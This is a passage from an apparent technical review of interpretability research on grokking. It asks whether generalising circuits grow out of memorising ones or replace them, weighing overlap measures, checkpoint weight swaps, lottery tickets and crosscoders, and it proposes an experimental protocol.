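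In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), Ou, Yao and colleagues found the same trend when they trained existing language models on invented biographies. At each checkpoint they selected a fixed number of connections as the circuit, from 8,000 in GPT-2 small to 50,000 in the largest models, and calculated the Jaccard index between that circuit and the final one. The index rose throughout training, quickly at first and then more slowly. Comparing the circuits' nodes (attention heads and whole layers of neurons) instead of their connections gave the same pattern.

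A rising index is weak evidence about where a circuit came from. The index has to reach 1 by the end, when the final circuit is compared with itself, so it would rise whether the original circuit grew into the final one or a different circuit slowly took over. Also comparing each checkpoint with the first would show how much of the original circuit remained.

Ou and colleagues also measured how evenly importance was spread over the connections, using entropy,

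H = −(P₁ log P₁ + P₂ log P₂ + … + Pₙ log Pₙ),

where Pᵢ is connection *i*'s share of the total importance. For four equally important connections, H is 1.39. If one connection has 97% of the importance and the other three have 1% each, H is only 0.17. In all four models entropy fell quickly at first, then more slowly, with the change coming after seven epochs in GPT-2 small and after one in the two largest models. Ou and colleagues interpret this as a switch from forming a circuit to optimising it.

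They then tested whether an early circuit still worked in the later model by running the connections selected at one checkpoint of GPT-2 small with the weights from other checkpoints. Connections chosen after the switch performed 54% better on average than those chosen before it. The circuits from before the switch also improved as training went on, so the early connections had not become useless. This test is better evidence about continuity than the Jaccard index, but the task was to learn new facts, which is closer to memorisation than to learning a rule.

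Other work describes the shape of a circuit without identifying its parts. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) found that measures such as how densely a circuit's parts are connected rose sharply during the first one and a half epochs and settled after about the fifth. These measures don't show whether the earlier and later circuits share parts, because two circuits could be equally dense and have none in common.

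*Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* proposes that grokking happens when a model's circuits become more stable across the subtasks of a task, and that forgetting happens when they become less stable. It reports supporting evidence from Llama-3.2-1B on tasks that include factual recall and logical reasoning. A model that starts using similar circuits for different subtasks has probably found a more general method. But it could have merged its old circuits or replaced them all with a new one, and comparing circuits across subtasks doesn't show which happened.

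### Grokking as joining an existing path

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, argue that grokking can extend a circuit that already works. They trained transformers that reuse the same weights at successive layers. The training data had 40,000 single facts and many two-step questions, such as when Barack's wife was born. They left 2,000 of the facts out of the two-step questions during training and used those facts for the test.

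The models fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct intermediate answer, "Michelle" in this example, began to appear in the middle layers for the test questions too. Performance on the final answers stabilised only after a million steps. But for facts that had appeared in two-step training questions, this path through the intermediate answer existed much earlier. Adding training questions for the test facts produced the same path within 300,000 steps, without the long delay. He, Zhang and colleagues concluded that grokking had gradually brought the remaining facts into a path that already existed in the models, rather than suddenly producing a new way of reasoning.

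This is a plausible case of reuse, but the researchers only checked, using the logit lens, whether the intermediate answer appeared in the middle layers. They did not compare neurons, heads or connections. They call the paths in grokked and non-grokked models "identical", but this test can't show that, because different sets of neurons could produce the same intermediate answer.

One of their experiments confirms that a learning curve can't identify a circuit. When they added practice only for facts used in the second step, accuracy on unseen questions still rose long after the models had fitted the training data. But these models reached the final answer without the correct intermediate one, and they were worse at combining new facts with old ones than models that had learned to use the intermediate answer.

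### Why the unit of comparison matters

The clearest overlap figures from before and after a change in training come from fine-tuning. For instruction tuning, Pandere and colleagues reported Jaccard values of 0.60 to 0.82 for attention heads but only 0.39 to 0.61 for connections. The lower figures for connections do not by themselves show that tuning mainly rewires the heads it keeps.

Part of the difference arises because a connection can stay in a circuit only if the parts at both ends stay. Suppose two circuits of equal size share 80% of their heads, which is a Jaccard index of 0.67. If heads drop out independently and nothing else changes, the circuits will share about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of their connections, and the index for connections will be 0.47. The same calculation converts the head values for Pandere and colleagues' three models into connection values of 0.39 to 0.68, which is close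 to what they found. Most of the apparent rewiring could therefore come from heads leaving the circuit.

Overlap between heads doesn't settle the question for neurons either, because a head or a whole layer can stay in a circuit while most of the computation inside it changes. Yao and colleagues' containment of 0.84 for single neurons in Pythia-1b is the kind of figure needed, but they studied a grammatical circuit becoming sparser, not a model that first memorised its examples and then generalised.

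## Which other tests can tell growth from replacement?

A part of a network can matter both early and late in training but do something different each time, and its function can also move to another part. Four other tests are more informative than overlap for telling growth from replacement: exchanging weights between checkpoints, interfering with training, following what each neuron does, and comparing features or subspaces instead of neurons. Few studies using these tests were about grokking, so they mostly show how well the tests work, not whether grokking involves growth or replacement.

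### Swapping weights between checkpoints

All the checkpoints from one training run have the same layout, so a researcher can copy some of the weights from one checkpoint into another. If the network's behaviour doesn't change, those weights can do the same job at both points in training.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) used this test on a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. Each training sequence had two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third image for the network to label. The third character always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. The network could therefore use in-context learning, which here means finding the matching character in the sequence and copying its label. It could also recall the label from memory, because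 each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training.

The network first learned to use the context, then moved to a hybrid strategy. It had learned the third character's label in training, but could give that label only if it appeared in the sequence. To find out which strategy was dominant, the researchers swapped the two labels in a sequence. Suppose X always had the label 24 in training and Y had 25, but a test sequence labels X as 25 and Y as 24. If the third character is X, in-context learning gives 25 and the hybrid strategy gives 24. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network had both strategies, and the balance between them shifted gradually.

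In both strategies, heads in the second layer attend to a label and copy it to the output. But heads in the first layer initially attend to the previous position, which links each label to the character before it, and later attend to their own position.

Singh and colleagues put the second-layer and output weights from the end of training into every earlier checkpoint. Except at the very start of training, the altered networks behaved almost exactly like the originals, even when in-context learning was dominant. They also held the first half of the network at one checkpoint's weights while the second half changed as it had in training, and the behaviour hardly changed after that checkpoint. The hybrid strategy had therefore reused the second layer, and the change of strategy came from the first layer.

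Another result suggests reuse. A one-layer network can learn the hybrid strategy, but the two-layer network's version depended heavily on the first layer. The two-layer network scored 98.7% on a test of the strategy, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy fell to 57.5% when the researchers removed the first layer's influence on where second-layer heads attend, and to 59.3% when they removed the first layer's influence on what those heads copy.

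Measuring overlap could easily have missed the change in the first layer. That layer's heads matter to both strategies, so ablation might select them at both stages even though their function changed. However, Singh and colleagues swapped whole layers rather than neurons, and their network came to rely more on memory, whereas a network that groks comes to rely on it less.

In a network that groks, a researcher could replace the weights of the neurons in the early set with their weights from the late checkpoint and leave the rest of the early network unchanged. This would work best where the neurons read the input numbers directly, as in Doshi and colleagues' addition network. If the later circuit is made from the early neurons, the altered network should still get its training examples right, and its test accuracy should rise. If a separate circuit replaced the early one, the early neurons'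 weights will have shrunk by the late checkpoint, so training accuracy should fall. The swap can't distinguish compression from overwriting, since the early neurons end up computing the rule in both cases.

A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one. If training doubles the first layer's outputs and halves the second layer's incoming weights, the network still computes the same function. But putting the old second layer into the new network would double that layer's inputs, and the network might fail even though neither layer's role had changed. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) combines swaps with probes (simple models trained to read information from activations) to separate changes in a language model's internal representations from changes in the output weights that read them.

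### Intervening during training

Swaps show whether parts are interchangeable, but not whether the later circuit could have formed without the earlier one. To test that, a researcher has to intervene during training. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop, but left this for future work.

Singh and colleagues did intervene, but they tested how the later strategy affected the earlier one. They randomly reassigned the labels in each training sequence, so that only in-context learning could work. A network that started from random weights made little progress for a long time, while one with its second-layer and output weights frozen at their final values from the original run learned quickly.

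Those weights came from a run that had already gone through in-context learning, which might have explained the advantage. The researchers therefore trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, and froze second-layer weights from various points in that run. Although this network had never used its second layer for in-context learning, weights from between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training still allowed in-context learning to form, while earlier and later weights did not.

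Here, the slow development of the later strategy helped the earlier one to appear, so overlap doesn't always mean that shared parts passed from the earlier solution to the later one. The strategies also competed. When the researchers switched checkpoints from the hybrid-only run to the original data, in-context learning appeared briefly if the hybrid strategy was still forming, but not if it was complete.

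Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a small mathematical model with four vectors, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖**a**‖²‖**d**‖².

E₁ is the error of the in-context strategy, which uses **a**, **b** and **c**, and E₂ is the error of the hybrid strategy, which uses **d**, **b** and **c**. Progress on **b** and **c** so helps both strategies, but the last term penalises the network when **a** and **d** are both large. The constant μ favours the hybrid strategy in the long run, because the loss can't reach zero through in-context learning alone. The hybrid strategy is slower to learn because **d** has 160 numbers and **a** only 20. In simulations, in-context learning appeared first and then faded.

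In the mathematical model, the faster strategy persists when μ is set to zero. To imitate this in the transformer, the researchers made the matching images identical, which makes in-context learning easier. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one. The mathematical model is a simplification, but it shows that two solutions can share parts and still compete.

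### What lottery tickets show about memorisation

The best-known interventions on grokking use lottery tickets, which are small subnetworks that learn well when trained alone from their starting weights. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, trained a network with 48 hidden neurons on addition modulo 67. They removed the 60% of weights with the smallest absolute values, reset the rest to their starting values, and trained the network again.

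When the subnetwork's weights were chosen after the full network had generalised, its test accuracy rose almost together with its training accuracy. Subnetworks chosen before generalisation never fully generalised. The delay between training and test accuracy also shrank in transformers and on other tasks, including sparse parity. Full networks with the same initial weight norm as the subnetwork took much longer to generalise, and networks pruned to the same sparsity by other methods did no better than the full network. Which connections remained therefore mattered more than their number or the size of their weights.

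The researchers also tracked how the mask, the list of weights to keep, changed during training. They measured the Jaccard distance between masks 2,000 epochs apart, which is the fraction of weights kept by at least one mask that aren't kept by both. It peaked between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy was changing fastest. Two unrelated masks that each keep 40% of the weights would have an expected distance of about 1 − 0.16/0.64, or 0.75. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints shows when the mask reorganised, but not how much of the memorising network's mask survived to the end. The masks also track weights, and a network can replace many of its connections while keeping every neuron.

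The experiment shows that a network with the right connections can generalise without a long period of memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the generalising circuit needs the memorising neurons. The researchers found those connections by training a network that had memorised first, so the mask may contain information from that period. They also didn't remove the memorising neurons. The network has only 48 neurons, so a ticket that keeps 40% of the weights may well include most of them.

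Another experiment by Minegishi and colleagues seems to support growth. They took a network that had memorised its training data, left its weights unchanged, and learned only which ones to remove. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs, so most of a generalising solution was already available among the memorising network's weights. Earlier work weakens this evidence, because it found subnetworks that perform well even in networks with random weights. Running the same search on the untrained network would show how much memorisation had contributed. The generalising circuit may also have started to form before the search began.

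### A more direct intervention

A better experiment would save a checkpoint soon after the network memorises and make two copies of it. In the first copy, the memorising neurons keep their weights and all other neurons get new random weights. The second copy does the reverse. If the later circuit grows from the memorising neurons, the first copy should generalise sooner than a new network does. If the circuit develops in other neurons, the second copy should generalise sooner instead, provided the circuit has started to form by the checkpoint.

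The comparison has to allow for time saved on memorisation. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, memorisation took about 1,400 epochs, so a copy that has already memorised might finish 1,400 epochs early without a head start on learning the rule. A saving of 4,000 epochs would be much harder to explain that way. Repeating the experiment with random groups of the same number of neurons would show whether any partly trained group gives a similar advantage.

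Freezing the early neurons is a less reliable test. Varma and colleagues theorise that a generalising circuit takes over because weight decay can shrink the memorising one. If freezing stops the memorising weights from shrinking, a separate generalising circuit might never take over, which would wrongly suggest that it depended on the early neurons.

### Following what each neuron does

Researchers can learn a lot without intervening if they track what components do as well as which set they belong to. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, compared the top 2% of heads for induction with the top 2% for function vectors in 12 fully trained models. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. Many function vector heads had started as induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. The two mechanisms would seem unrelated if researchers looked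 only at the final sets.

At every checkpoint of the addition network, a researcher could split each neuron's contribution to the right answer into the part from the key frequencies and the remainder. Liu and Lu's filtering shows how to separate these two parts in a finished network. He and colleagues' work on competing frequencies gives a reason to look earlier in training, because a neuron's eventual frequency may already be visible in its starting weights.

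The next step would be to correlate each neuron's non-wave contribution during memorisation with its wave contribution after grokking, across all neurons. A strong positive correlation would mean that neurons important for memorisation later became important for the rule, while a negative one would suggest that other neurons took over. This test needs no threshold for selecting neurons. However, neurons that start with large weights might contribute more to both measures, so the calculation should control for initial weight size.

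The checkpoints must be close together to show whether a neuron's stored answers fade before a wave appears in it or are still there while the wave develops. If the answers fade first, that points to overwriting. An overlap is consistent with growth or with two circuits in the same neuron.

*MINAR* (2026) describes a case close to compression in a network that learned the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths. When the final circuit's parameters were tested at earlier points in training, they generalised later than the full network did. A circuit that generalised existed by epoch 1,000, but it was much larger than the final one. In another example, the smallest circuit didn't appear until about epoch 18,000. The early circuit depended on its extra parameters, so regularisation was simplifying the circuit and not just removing leftover parameters. But this circuit already generalised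 when the simplification began, so the result doesn't show that a memorising circuit can shrink into a generalising one.

### Comparing features across checkpoints

A computation may also move between neurons without changing. Comparing the features that sparse autoencoders find can reveal this, but matching features between separate autoencoders is unreliable because autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn partly different features.

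A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one list of features for all the checkpoints at once:

activations at checkpoint *c* ≈ f₁(x)d₁ᶜ + f₂(x)d₂ᶜ + … + bᶜ.

Here fᵢ(x) is how active feature *i* is on input x, and this value is the same at every checkpoint. The feature's direction at checkpoint *c* is dᵢᶜ, and bᶜ is a constant. The length of dᵢᶜ measures the feature's strength at that checkpoint, so when a feature fades, the length falls close to zero but the feature keeps its place on the list.

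Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Many features began to form around step 1,000, and most then lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. But their directions before and after step 1,000 were almost at right angles, and kept rotating slowly afterwards. A feature can therefore persist while the direction that represents it changes. Ge and colleagues studied the activations passed between layers, not hidden neurons, so this doesn't show that the sets of active neurons were also replaced.

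Crosscoders could also make errors, either by assigning two unrelated features to one entry or by splitting one feature into several. Ge and colleagues found no sign of unrelated features sharing an entry in their interpretability checks, but they saw occasional splitting among very active features. Splitting could make a feature that had persisted look as if a new one had replaced it.

A feature's strength also doesn't show whether the model uses it for a given task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated how much removing each feature would affect subject–verb agreement at three checkpoints, then calculated

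share of feature *i* at checkpoint *c* = |effect at *c*| / (sum of |effect| over all three checkpoints).

In Pythia-1B, a feature for the word "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Many important features mattered at both of the last two checkpoints, but new ones kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off. The shares don't show whether an effect is helpful or harmful, so a feature that first helped the model and later hindered it could look as if it had kept its role.

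Bayazit and colleagues also found what looks like compression in BLOOM, a multilingual model. Early in training, BLOOM often had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages. By the end, it had more features that worked across several languages. The researchers describe this as features merging. A crosscoder can show that the general features appear as the specific ones fade, but the same pattern would appear if the general features had developed separately.

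### The same algorithm in more places

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) compares subspaces, which are sets of directions in a layer's activations. Schiffman looks for directions in which the activations vary a lot and the outputs are sensitive to that variation, then tests them by ablation. If keeping only these directions preserves performance and removing them reduces it to near chance, Schiffman calls them an algorithmic core.

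He trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53 and found that their cores formed at grokking, around epoch 800. To identify what a core computes, he fitted a matrix to the change in its activations when an input goes up by one. In a network that adds with waves, this change should be a rotation. The matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how it turns and stretches its input, showed that the change became a rotation at grokking.

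As training continued to epoch 20,000 with weight decay on, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed the same, but eliminating the behaviour required removing many more dimensions. The networks were spreading the same computation over more frequencies, close to the maximum of 26. The cores stayed compact in networks where Schiffman turned off weight decay after grokking.

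A penalty on large weights can make a circuit bigger because spreading the same total strength over more frequencies lowers the penalty. If one frequency provides a total strength of 1, the penalty is proportional to 1² = 1. If two equally useful frequencies each provide 0.5, it is proportional to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

This could lower the overlap between neurons without any change of algorithm. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 neurons carry memorisation, and 90 of the 100 neurons in the generalising circuit just after grokking come from that set, so containment is 0.90. If the circuit later spreads to 300 neurons, 110 of them from the early set, containment falls to 110/200, or 0.55, while the chance baseline rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Schiffman measured dimensions rather than neurons, but the late checkpoint should still come soon after test accuracy levels off.

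Comparing subspaces can have the same problem. In another experiment, Schiffman trained three transformers from different random seeds to predict a sequence with four possible states. Their cores were nearly at right angles, although the information in them matched almost perfectly and the networks had learned the same dynamics. None of these networks had developed from another, so finding the same algorithm in two places is not evidence that one circuit grew into the other.

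### A combined protocol

The tests complement one another, so they could be used together on a network small enough to train repeatedly, such as a wide, single-hidden-layer network trained on addition.

1. Train several networks with different seeds and save checkpoints often. Fix the selection method, thresholds and main comparisons before looking at the results.
2. Take the early checkpoint when training accuracy is high but excluded loss has not started to rise, and the late one soon after test accuracy levels off.
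3. Measure containment between them, with a matched chance baseline and a repeat baseline, and compare the checkpoints in between.
4. Track each neuron's wave and non-wave contributions, and check whether neurons that join the circuit take over functions from those that leave.
5. Give the early set its late weights and test the altered network on training and unseen examples.
6. Make the two partly reset copies and compare how long they take to generalise with new networks and random groups of neurons.
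7. Compare the algorithm at the later checkpoints using features or cores, so that a change of location doesn't count as a change of method.

It would also help to repeat the protocol in a wider network and with a few wrong labels in the training data. The table lists the results that would count most strongly against each account.

| Account | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Compression | Containment near chance in a wide network, or no advantage from keeping the early neurons beyond the time saved on memorisation |
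| Parallel circuits | Containment far above the matched baseline in a wide network, together with a clear advantage from keeping the early neurons |
| Reuse | No group of neurons that keeps its function from the early circuit to the late one |
| Overwriting | Early neurons that speed up generalisation much more than random groups, and whose old contributions broaden instead of disappearing |
| Gradual handover | Late neurons that never take over a function from the neurons that leave |

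High containment with no advantage from keeping the early neurons would count against compression, but it could still mean either that one circuit overwrote the other or that both circuits share the same neurons. The tracked contributions could help distinguish these. With overwriting, the stored answers should disappear as the wave grows in the same neuron, even with weak weight decay. If two circuits share the neuron, weak weight decay should leave both contributions in place for much longer.
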